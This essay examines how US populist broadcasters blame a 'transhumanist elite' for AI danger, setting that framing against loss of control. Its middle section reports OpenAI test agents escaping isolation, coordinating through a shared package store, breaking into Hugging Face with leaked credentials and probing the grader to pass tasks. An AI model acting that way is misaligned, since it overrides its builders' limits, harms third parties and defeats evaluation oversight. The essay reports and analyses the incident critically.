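# The Transhumanist Elite as the AI Threat in Populist Broadcasting

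## What loss of control means, and who the populist broadcasters are

Several populist broadcasters in the United States, most of them on the political right, treat artificial intelligence as a threat to ordinary people and blame the technologists who build it. They often describe these technologists as transhumanists, people who want to use technology to carry humans past their biological limits. In this elite framing of AI danger, AI is the deliberate or greedy project of a small group hostile to everyone else. Many AI researchers also distrust the builders, and some also worry that AI systems might one day escape everyone's control, including the builders'.

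The two worries differ on whether AI would still be dangerous if different people ran it. Someone who thinks it would be safe will want to replace the people in charge with people who have the right loyalties or values (the right-people remedy). Others think this would leave at least part of the danger in place.

The "no" answer is not limited to the right either. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) sorts American AI politics into six camps, one of which, the "AI Populists", gets its money from tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, sums up that camp's belief as "the problem is who controls AI, not the technology". She lists the "MAGA Populists", the camp closest to the broadcasters, separately.

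### Three dangers

Loss of control means AI systems acting against the wishes of everyone, including their builders, in ways people cannot stop or correct. For example, a family asks an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) to cut the electricity bill, and the agent switches off the freezer. When the father tries to switch it back on, he can't, because the agent has changed the password to keep the bill from rising again. Neither the family nor the company that sold the agent wanted the freezer off.

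Misuse by outsiders is different. For example, a fraudster might use an AI program to imitate a young man's voice on the phone and ask his grandmother for bail money. The program does what its user asked, and the harm comes from the user.

In power concentration, a small group uses AI that obeys it to dominate everyone else. For example, a mayor could hand the town's policing, permits and benefits to AI systems that take orders only from him. These systems would replace the clerks and constables who could have refused a crooked order.

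Replacing the people in charge would have a different effect in each case. An honest mayor would improve the town at once, although the obedient machinery would still be there for the next mayor. The grandmother would be only a little safer, since the fraudster never worked for the builder and a more careful builder could only make the voice program harder to abuse. The freezer would stay off, because nobody in that house meant any harm.

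The freezer needed alignment. Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its builders or users intend, but people also use the word loosely for AI that is good. It is safer to ask separately whether a system does what its builder wants and whether its builder wants good things. The mayor's systems are aligned in the technical sense, but they serve bad aims. A charity could have the opposite problem if its staff meant well but their system did something else. Success at alignment can even make power concentration worse, because an AI system is more useful to a tyrant when it does what he wants.

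The questions overlap in one way, because the builder's character also affects the risk of losing control. A reckless builder is more likely to release a system that does not do what it should, or to fail to monitor it. An argument about AI danger that left out the builders would therefore be incomplete.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The intrusion resulted from a routine test and, according to OpenAI's technical report, lasted from July 11 to July 13.

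The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI system can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at full strength, and it intended the agents to work alone, without the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness could not be exploited. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

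Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to communicate despite their isolation. They could all install software from one shared store, and on July 8 an agent left a request for help in the names of folders there. Others found it and answered. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gives the fullest count. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. By then agents had reached the open internet through a flaw in the software store and had obtained 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials from a public dataset. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

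Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an effort to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on plain cheating, with agents looking for solutions online. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing mark. OpenAI's version of the scorer in fact never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the operation gained them nothing.

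OpenAI described the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". A company has its own reasons for how it describes an accident, so METR's access matters. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They found agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. OpenAI could redact what it considered confidential, and there was so much material that the three investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR itself calls often unreliable. The counts are therefore best treated as good estimates. The finding that the agents acted against their instructions is better supported, because both investigations reached it.

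This was half of what loss of control means. The agents acted against the wishes of their builder and of Hugging Face, but people could still stop them. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to begin shutting down the test runs, and the company later locked away the model that had driven most of the activity. The timing is worrying, though, because the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert.

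Critics of OpenAI also have plenty to cite here. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". One came on June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm. OpenAI's responders traced it to agents using the software store as a message board, the same trick that made the July attack possible, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had rewarded similar cheating, which may have taught the model to cheat.

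Greater care at OpenAI might well have prevented the break-in, but better intentions alone probably would not have, since nothing in either investigation suggests that anyone there wanted Hugging Face attacked.

### Populism and transhumanism

Political scientists use "populist" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it often means little more than popular and angry. Under the definition Cas Mudde proposed in 2004, which many of his colleagues have since adopted, populism is the view that society is divided into a pure people and a corrupt elite, and that politics should express the people's general will. The division is moral, rather than between rich and poor or left and right, and populists of different parties identify different groups as the elite, such as bankers in one country and civil servants in another.

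An argument that is populist in this sense can still be true, since some elites are corrupt. But it has one innocent party and one guilty one, so it is hard to fit in a harm from AI that neither wanted. The freezer is therefore an awkward case for a populist, and so is the Hugging Face attack, unless one tells it purely as a story about OpenAI.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, sometimes by merging with machines. Humanity Plus, one of the movement's main organisations, writes on its *Philosophy* page, "Transhumanism, at its core, is humanitarian. Technology is a tool." It argues that people have always used tools to overcome their limitations, and that a tool can be useful without being worshipped. The page also advertises an October 2023 debate between three transhumanists and Joe Allen of Bannon's *War Room*, whom it calls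 an "attack dog".

One of the three was Natasha Vita-More, who wrote the first edition of her *Transhumanist Manifesto* in 1983, more than thirty years before OpenAI was founded. The movement is separate from today's AI companies, and a person can hold transhumanist views without building AI. Some AI builders have talked about merging with machines, but plenty of AI engineers are not transhumanists.

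### The broadcasters

Steve Bannon ran the news site Breitbart before becoming chief strategist in Donald Trump's first White House. When Inskeep profiled him for the public radio network NPR in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (2025), on the eve of Trump's second inauguration, his main platform was *War Room*, the show he has hosted since 2019. A July transcript in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon on Trump's Thursday prime-time address* (2026) shows that he was still presenting it on the cable channel Real America's Voice. The show runs for four hours every weekday. The size of its audience is hard to determine. The Wikipedia article *War Room (podcast)* cites a chart site that regularly places it among the ten leading American political podcasts, but a ranking does not show how many people listen.

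Joe Allen, who wrote the book *Dark Aeon*, is the same show's "transhumanist editor", though he opposes transhumanism. According to Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, he has a master's from Boston University, where he studied religion and how evolution and cognitive science help explain it, and he has toured the world as an arena rigger for rock concerts and cage fights. He had been touring the country with a group called Humans First when Weiss (2026) met him in July 2026 for *Two Drinks with. . . Steve Bannon’s ‘Transhumanist Editor’*.

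Tucker Carlson hosted a prime-time programme on Fox News until the network dropped him in 2023, and he now runs his own company, the Tucker Carlson Network. His audience is the best documented of the six. Edison Research ranks podcasts by how many Americans aged 13 and over they reach each week. It placed his show 20th in the country for the last quarter of 2025, according to Talkers' *Edison Research Releases Top 50 Podcasts Report for Q4 of 2025* (2026). *The Joe Rogan Experience* came first on that list and was still first in the third quarter of 2026, according to Podnews' *The Top 50 Podcasts in the US for Q4 2025* (2026), which covers the later quarter despite its title.

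*The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources* (Shearer, Eddy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 9,482 American adults about 30 news sources. Nine per cent of Republicans, including independents who lean Republican, said they regularly got news from Carlson's network, compared with 1 per cent of Democrats. Among Republicans, 22 per cent regularly got news from Rogan and 57 per cent from Fox News. Most Republicans had never heard of Carlson's network, but more trusted it than distrusted it (14 per cent of all Republicans against 6 per cent).

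Glenn Beck is a syndicated radio host who left Fox News in 2011 and founded the media company TheBlaze. According to SSRS, the research firm that now includes Edison, the podcast of his radio programme had 11 per cent more weekly listeners in the second quarter of 2026 than in the last quarter of 2024. The audience for Carlson's show grew by 13 per cent over the same period. SSRS gave only the percentages, not the number of listeners.

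Alex Jones built his following on Infowars, the conspiracy-minded show and website he founded in 1999. Outside that following, he is best known for claiming that the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax. Courts ordered him to pay the victims' families more than a billion dollars over that claim. Pew's list of 30 sources did not include Infowars, *War Room* or TheBlaze, so the survey does not measure the reach of any of the three.

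Unlike the others, Wynton Hall is more a writer than a broadcaster. He is social media director at Breitbart and wrote *Code Red*, a 2026 book on the politics of AI. About a third of American adults surveyed by Shearer and colleagues had heard of Breitbart. Its regular readers and the audiences of Newsmax and Carlson's network were the most conservative and most Republican in the survey. Among Democrats, 1 per cent trusted the site and 26 per cent distrusted it.

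## What AI builders have said about replacing or merging with humans

The broadcasters can draw on real quotations. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, have both talked about humans merging with machines. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton have a reputation for welcoming the replacement of humans by AI. The investor Peter Thiel once paused when an interviewer asked him whether humanity should survive.

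When AI builders talk about replacing or merging with humans, they may be expressing a hope, a forecast or a warning. They can predict an outcome without wanting it. The portrayal of them as a threatening transhumanist elite is accurate only if at least some of them want humans to be replaced or merged with machines.

### Merging as a defence

In 2017, when OpenAI was a small research group that few people had heard of, Altman, in *The Merge*, argued that people and machines had already begun to join. He used the word loosely. The phones and social media feeds that steer people's moods were an early stage for him, and later stages might involve electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought superhuman AI was certain to come unless humanity destroyed itself first. Humans could then serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence"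 and fade away on a side branch of evolution, or they could work out how to merge successfully. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main software.)

Altman wanted humans to merge with AI. He reasoned that if both want to be the dominant species, they will come into conflict, so it is better to have one team whose members all care about each other. He warned that humans could fade away and hoped for a merger instead, though it was a bleak hope, since he called it "probably our best-case scenario". He ended by asking for worldwide coordination, which a conspirator would be unlikely to do.

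Altman left out the possibility that people might decide not to build a rival species. He wrote that the process "probably cannot be stopped" while helping to lead an organisation working on it. Someone who wants to stay an ordinary human among ordinary humans has good reason to dislike the post, however kindly he meant it.

Many of Altman's readers go further than he did. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even his good outcome means "the complete disappearance of humanity". That follows only if a person who merges with a machine stops being human, which is hard to believe if the merger is only a friendship with a chatbot. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likens the merger to the Borg, the cyborgs in *Star Trek* who absorb every species they meet. The headline of The WinePress's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Predicts Man And Machine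 Will 'Merge'* gives 2025 to 2027 as his predicted date, but Altman had written that most guesses in Silicon Valley fell between 2025 and 2075.

*War Room* has used the post too, and its transhumanism editor, Joe Allen, treats Altman and Musk as rivals pursuing the same goal. In a Nashville talk that The Blaze wrote up, he described a future in which humanity merges with machines or gets left behind. Allen has much of the detail right. Altman does have a brain-interface company, for example, and The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* puts its valuation at $850 million before it had fully launched. The Blaze's writer also claims that the transhumanist vision "explicitly embraces" what Allen calls "cultural and perhaps even biological genocide", but in 2017 Altman described humanity's fading away as the thing to avoid.

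More recently, Altman has written that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not "entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) contrasts this statement with his 2017 post and finds it hard to believe. The two are more consistent than the magazine allows, because in 2017 Altman already preferred merging people with machines to replacing them. But the 2017 post presented AI as a competitor, while he now describes it as a tool, which people own and can put down.

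Musk used the boot loader comparison three years before Altman did. On 3 August 2014, according to Arena Magazine, he posted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately looking more probable. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task.) On 2 April 2025 he wrote that it "increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". This time he didn't say he hoped it was untrue, and by then his company xAI was spending heavily on its own models. Oligarch Watch, in *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act*, interprets him as almost saying that the point of humanity is to produce its replacement. Musk's sentence is a forecast, but the comparison invites that reading because a boot loader's only job is to start other software.

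Three months later Musk said that AI would "most likely" turn out well for humanity, and that he would want to be there to see it even if it did not (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). This sounds more like fatalism than malice, but it is not very reassuring, because Musk could slow his own company down.

Elon Musk's explanation of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, has hardly changed in nine years. In April 2017 he posted that its aim was to "avoid AI becoming other". Fortune (2017) explained "other" as something like Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films that tries to wipe out humankind. A year later he said the ultimate goal was "long-term symbiosis with artificial intelligence". According to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019), he saw medical uses of implants as a step towards this. In April 2026, testifying in his lawsuit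 against OpenAI, he still described the goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

Allen is therefore right that Musk's plans for the implants go well beyond paralysed patients. But the Blaze's account of the talk omits Musk's stated reason for the implant, which is protection against AI. That may be a poor reason, because a faster connection to a machine does not give the machine its user's goals. Somebody would still have to solve alignment before the implant could offer that protection.

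Musk no longer seems to expect humans to stay in charge even with such help. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to be "along for the ride". But he found it difficult to imagine humans being in charge once they had only 1 per cent of the combined intelligence of humans and AI. He thought the best anyone could do was to give AI good values. This comes close to a forecast of loss of control, and Musk made no exception for himself. It is hard to reconcile with the idea of an elite that means to rule through its machines.

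### Welcoming a successor

Altman and Musk would like humans to survive, but some technologists welcome succession, the idea that AI should or will replace humanity as the leading form of life. Broadcasters looking for an AI builder who is content to see humans replaced are more likely to find one in this group.

Page is mentioned most often, because of an argument he had with Musk in about 2015. Musk says Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly prefers humans to the digital life of the future. Musk added on the witness stand that when he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page answered that it would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*.

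Musk had a stake in this story because he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, and the story gave that mission a noble origin. He told the court that Page's insult was "the reason OpenAI exists". The jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but a verdict about OpenAI's duties as a charity does not establish what Page said at a party.

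The physicist Max Tegmark, who also witnessed the argument, gives a more useful account in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. A *Wall Street Journal* essay retells his account, and Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes that essay at length. According to Tegmark, Page made a "passionate" case that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. Tegmark also reports that Page used the word "specieist" and was confident that things would almost certainly turn out well if people left digital minds free.

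Page probably held the general view, and it was a hope. It is less certain that he said extinction would be fine, because that claim rests on Musk's memory of a private quarrel. Page appears never to have given his version in public.

Richard Sutton has argued publicly for a decade that humans should accept being succeeded by AI. He teaches at the University of Alberta and shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. In a 2015 talk quoted in *Can Humanity Survive AI*, he asked his audience to suppose that everything failed and AI killed everyone, then asked whether it was "so bad" that humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In a later talk he said that "we should not resist succession".

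He set out his reasoning most fully in a conversation with Patel. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed today's humans. He said the result could be good or bad but encouraged people to think positively about it. He ranked the arrival of designed minds with the formation of stars, planets and life as one of the great stages of the universe, and thought humanity should be proud of bringing it about.

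The first step is weaker than it looks, because governments that agree on very little have still held back particular technologies, such as human cloning, and they would not need a shared philosophy to hold back this one. Patel accepted all four steps but objected to Sutton's relaxed attitude. He pointed out that future humans would be our kin too, but if we learned that they were going to be Nazis, we would not feel relaxed about handing them power. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls the atom bombs, and that insisting that the future go our way is a kind of entitlement. He agreed that change should be voluntary, but did not explain how anybody could decline a change he considered inevitable.

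When the *Journal*'s essayist asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he said, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." He thought humanity's disappearance "would be OK" if people really were keeping the universe from being as good as it could be. He made these remarks directly to the essayist, and they were not clipped from a warning. He has not retreated from the general view. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he told an audience in Shanghai in September 2025 that AI was the next step in the evolution of the universe. In his abstract for another talk, *The future of AI*, he recommends meeting it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

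Yet Sutton is an odd fit for a controlling elite, because he runs none of the big AI companies and objects to control. NUS News quotes him telling a Singapore audience that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", a claim that would fit on *War Room*. He applies the same principle to machines. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a Toronto talk in which he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

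It is hard to say how many people in AI agree with him. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, told the *Journal*'s essayist that such talk was common at researchers' dinners and parties. He thought that few people actually believed it, but that those who did held "stations of great influence". Stuart Russell, a leading AI safety researcher, mentioned the view in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* to disagree with it, and joked about putting it to a vote.

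### Thiel's pause

In June 2025, *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Thiel for his podcast. After describing people who see AI as a route to a successor species or to a merger of mind and machine, Douthat suggested that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel paused, and Douthat told him it was a long hesitation. The coverage that followed typically put the hesitation in the headline, as Complex did with *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked if the Human Race Should Survive*.

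Thiel paused, then answered yes. He added that he also wanted radical solutions to humanity's problems, and complained that the changes people now make to their bodies are too small. The pause is poor evidence of his views, because an awkward speaker may hesitate before a loaded question for many reasons. But the rest of his answer shows strong transhumanist sympathies and a desire for people to live much longer. Allen also considers him a transhumanist. In Nashville, Allen proposed a satirical set of transhumanist trading cards that would include Thiel, and mentioned rumours about transfusions of young blood.

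Since then Thiel has mostly talked about the Antichrist. Fortune (2026) traces his theory from four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, which he repeated near the Vatican in March 2026, to two essays in the Catholic-leaning journal *First Things*. Thiel thinks the Antichrist might have looked like a mad scientist in earlier centuries but is now more likely to be someone who gains power by promising to protect people from science. He has not become more cautious about technology, whatever the pause meant.

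### Transhumanists who warn about AI

The label "transhumanist" covers both the people building AI and the people trying to stop them, so it doesn't distinguish between the two groups. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did more than any other to spread the fear that AI might escape human control. In 1998, he and fellow philosopher David Pearce had founded the World Transhumanist Association, which later renamed itself Humanity Plus and is the group that calls Allen an attack dog.

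In the late 1990s and early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky was a prominent member of the Extropians mailing list, where much of modern transhumanism took shape, and he was eager for superintelligence to arrive. He later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes an online debate in January 2026 that reunited him with Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, who had also been on the list.

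They disagreed, and Vita-More told the others, "We're not aligned." Yudkowsky said that nobody understands what goes on inside today's AI systems and that a superintelligence built the same way would kill everyone. He wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. More replied that everyone alive is already dying of old age and that AI could help, so refusing to build it has victims too. Others in the debate preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to Yudkowsky's demand for certainty. They also suggested that people might evolve alongside AI by merging with it, but Yudkowsky was sceptical. Mindplex's writer is openly transhumanist, but he reports the quarrel plainly enough.

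More's point about ageing is a good answer to the charge that transhumanists hate people, because wanting everybody to live for centuries is not obviously hostile to them. It is a much weaker argument for building AI quickly. Humanity survives even though old age kills individuals, but the disaster Yudkowsky fears would kill everyone, including the people More hopes to save.

The label also covers people who disagree about replacement. A transhumanist who hopes to live forever does not want to be succeeded. Sutton thinks humans should be proud of what comes after them, and a person can agree with him without wanting to change human bodies. Allen, to his credit, knows how easily people misuse the word. In the Nashville talk he mocked those who think the historian Yuval Noah Harari is a transhumanist, and called Harari "probably the greatest anti-tech propagandist of our time".

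### Critics outside the populist right

Many people who would never listen to Bannon also think the builders' beliefs are the danger. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call those beliefs TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements, starting with transhumanism. The label covers many people who warn about AI as well as those who build it, so it separates the two groups no better than the broadcasters' word does. But Torres and Gebru use it to trace a shared intellectual history, and people can belong to those movements without wanting to build anything.

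In a 2025 essay, the historian Jill Lepore connected Musk's ideas with technocracy, a 1930s movement to replace politicians with engineers. Musk's grandfather was one of its leaders in Canada. Fortune (2026) cites another historian, Rebecca Charbonneau, in an account of critics who think Musk's effort to preserve humanity may endanger it. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, examined Silicon Valley's plans for space colonies, immortality and superintelligence and found most of them scientifically implausible. James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities in Ireland, has argued that prophecies about superintelligence make the power of a few companies look inevitable and distract from the harm AI does now.

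These critics and Allen often quote the same men, and both suspect that a few rich people are deciding everyone's future. But Becker and O'Sullivan treat superintelligence largely as hype that benefits the people promoting it, while *War Room* treats it as something the builders may well achieve.

The claim that the only problem is the people in charge fits the sceptics' position better than *War Room*'s. If no machine will ever be capable of escaping, then only the owners are a concern. Someone who expects a machine far cleverer than any human still has to explain why it would behave for better owners. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't prove that superintelligence is coming, but it makes it harder for the sceptics to dismiss disobedient AI as a sales pitch, because it was not a story anyone told to raise money.

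### How much of the premise holds

The broadcasters are right that some of the most powerful people in AI are building it even though they expect humans to lose their place as the leading species, or to keep it only by merging with machines. The public never agreed to this, and critics can object to it while quoting AI builders accurately.

The broadcasters are less convincing when they describe a single group with a single plan. Musk says that he helped found OpenAI to oppose Page, and he later took Altman to court. Altman and Musk offer merging as a way to avoid the succession that Sutton tells people to embrace. Calling them all transhumanists makes these men sound like colleagues and groups Yudkowsky with them.

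There is no good evidence here that any of these AI builders wants people harmed. The closest is Sutton's statement that he could accept human extinction under certain conditions, and Page may have said something similar. Accepting extinction doesn't support a broadcaster's claim of a plot to cause it, though the difference might seem slight to the people who would die. A man who is indifferent to human extinction is still a bad person to put in charge of AI, and people can want him removed without believing that he is trying to cause it.

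## How blame moves from the machine to its maker

Broadcasters who dislike the AI companies often accuse them both of building something nobody will be able to control and of planning to use it to control everybody else. These accusations describe different machines, because the companies could not rule with a machine that had escaped their control. The difference is easy to miss because both accusations make the companies look bad.

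It is reasonable to blame builders for what their machines do, but people can decide who is at fault without knowing what would keep them safe. If a man keeps a tiger in his garden and it gets out, his neighbours are right to blame him. They would still be in danger if a nicer man kept the tiger behind the same fence.

### Entman's four functions

Entman's (1993) concept of framing is useful for analyzing such arguments. In *Framing*, he described it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Frames can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgment and suggest a remedy. His example was American news about the cold war. Reporters picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them for atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

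Entman added that a single sentence can perform several of these functions, and that a text need not perform all four. When a broadcaster uses "transhumanist" as an accusation, the word performs two by itself, because it names the people causing the trouble and implies that something is wrong with them.

A frame can mislead without containing a false statement. Entman illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes to fight it. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. With the options described this way, 72 per cent chose the certain one. When the same option was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 per cent chose it. Entman concluded that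 what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. A broadcaster could quote Sutton and Altman accurately and still never ask whether a kinder developer would also be unable to control the machine.

Here are the four functions for each way of presenting AI danger:

| | Loss of control | Elite framing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI systems act against everyone's wishes, and people cannot stop them | A small group uses AI to dominate or replace ordinary people |
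| Cause | Nobody knows how to make very capable AI reliably do what its builders intend | The builders are greedy, hungry for power or hostile to ordinary people |
| Moral judgment | Building it anyway is reckless, though nobody wants the disaster | The builders are wicked and the public is innocent |
| Remedy | Nobody builds it until someone can show that it will stay under control | Take AI away from these builders |

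The blame shifts when the speaker names a cause. He can begin by warning that nobody can stop AI, then attribute the problem to the greed of the people who make it. His judgment and remedy follow from that greed, so the remedy addresses a different problem from the one he started with.

The left-wing journalist Chris Hedges openly moves the blame from the machine to its makers. He opens his interview with Jill Lepore, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, by describing the Hugging Face break-in, and says that the swarm of agents "developed its own goals rather than those assigned to it". He then turns to Lepore's new book and remarks that the people who wield AI worry her most. In his introduction he goes further, saying that the greatest risk is "not the technology itself but the military-contracting capitalists behind it". That may be true, but the swarm is strange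 evidence for it, because in his account the capitalists had lost control of the technology.

Some writers leave most of the blame on the machine. According to Mother Jones (2026), the British writer Paul Kingsnorth argues in his bestseller *Against the Machine* that technology is a partly sentient being with its own anti-human, anti-Christian agenda. Few engineers would agree, but his view is closer than Hedges's to the concern about losing control of AI, because if Kingsnorth were right, replacing the engineers would achieve very little.

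### Three kinds of guilty builder

Critics accuse AI builders of three kinds of guilt, and the man with the tiger could be guilty of any of them. He may be careless and let the tiger out through a rotten fence. He may have trained it to maul people on command. Or he may believe that tigers deserve the village more than the villagers do, and open the gate himself.

Anyone who accuses reckless builders of making a machine that escapes has to believe that people cannot control it, at least with current methods. The usual reason is that engineers train a modern AI system on enormous amounts of data rather than writing it line by line, and much of its behaviour emerges during training. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares, distinguishes systems that people "grow" from systems they "craft", and raises the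 problem of "alien drives" that emerge in training.

This reason does not depend on the builder's character. A kind builder's system could develop alien drives as easily as a greedy builder's. The kind builder might well test more carefully, but if either system escaped, its builder would be among the victims.

When the builders are malign, the machine obeys them, and the danger is that the wrong people control it. A guest on another episode of Clearer Thinking imagined someone who had a superintelligence as far above humans as humans are above ants. He said that person could develop technologies that are hard to imagine now and would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the world.

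But a superintelligence would give its owner an advantage only if it did what he wanted. Someone who fears a dictator with a superintelligence is therefore quite optimistic about alignment, since they assume his engineers have solved it. A dictator could also gain a lot of power with weaker systems that obeyed him most of the time, so power may become concentrated before superintelligence exists.

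The accusations of recklessness and malice conflict because builders who lose control of a machine cannot use it to dominate anyone. Evidence for one accusation is therefore usually evidence against the other. The Hugging Face break-in makes it more plausible that OpenAI will lose control of a future system, but it also makes OpenAI's agents look like unreliable tools for domination.

Someone can fear both an obedient machine and an escaped one without contradiction. She may not know whether engineers will solve alignment, and may dislike what happens in either case. She may expect AI to obey a few rich men for a while, then stop as it becomes more capable. Or she may think the builders want to dominate everyone but will fail, since a would-be tyrant can be a bad engineer. But she should say which machine she has in mind when she proposes a remedy, because taking AI away from a tyrant helps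 only if he still controls it.

The third accusation, that builders want AI to replace humanity, avoids this conflict. If they do, the machine's escape is their plan, so a speaker can describe a machine that nobody controls and still blame a villain who gets what he wants. This would not be loss of control in the strict sense, because the builders' wishes would be fulfilled, but everyone else would notice no difference.

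This accusation fits Sutton's published views fairly well, except that he runs no big AI company. It also fits Page, if Musk's memory is accurate. It fits Altman and Musk badly. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, made it at the 2025 National Conservatism conference during a heated exchange with Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir. According to Mother Jones, Miller said that people in the AI industry view the human species as "a biological 'bootloader,' as they say" for superintelligence. Miller presented this as their plan, but Altman used the comparison for a fate he wanted to avoid, and Musk, when he first used it, said he hoped it was untrue.

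In the same answer, Miller said the industry wanted mass unemployment and was planning for communism based on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. A company that meant to discard the human race would have no reason to pay people a basic income, though different people in the industry might want each of these things.

A builder who wants AI to replace humanity could still end up with a successor he does not want. According to Tegmark, Page expected free digital minds to turn out well. But if a machine wiped out humanity and then spent eternity on something pointless, such as counting to ever higher numbers, Page would have his digital life but hardly the next great step in cosmic evolution. People who welcome succession therefore need alignment too, unless they don't care what comes next.

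### Tegmark and Bannon on *War Room*

Tegmark, the physicist who witnessed Page's argument with Musk, appeared on *War Room* on 22 October 2025, in an episode promoting a statement against superintelligence that his Future of Life Institute had organised. He said that nobody knows how to control superintelligence. He also attacked "transhumanist craziness". Bannon, for his part, explained the danger by greed and power. (Anyone looking up the episode should be careful with the machine-made transcript, which puts Joe Allen's name on Tegmark's lines.)

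Tegmark's remarks are compatible, since people can be reckless out of greed, haste or devotion to a dream, including a transhumanist one. He gave more of his reasoning in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), published five days after the *War Room* episode. He said most people want AI tools that they can control "by definition", such as tools for curing cancer or eliminating traffic accidents, while the companies want to build a "new, smarter species". He likened this to letting aliens with superior technology invade, and he did not think "unelected tech nerds in San Francisco" should make the decision.

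Tegmark's insult is about who has the right to decide, so it would make little sense to answer him by finding more trustworthy people to let the aliens in. The weak part of his argument is the claim that tools are controllable by definition, because people find out whether they can control a system by using it. OpenAI sells its AI as a tool, but its agents broke into Hugging Face, and by Tegmark's definition they had stopped being tools before the company noticed.

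Bannon's explanation could fit either a machine that escapes its builders or one that obeys them. Greed could lead a company to hurry, skip tests and release a machine it doesn't understand, which might then escape. A desire for power could lead to the same result if the builders are wrong about how the machine will behave. But if Bannon thinks they will get the power they want, he has to assume that the machine will obey them.

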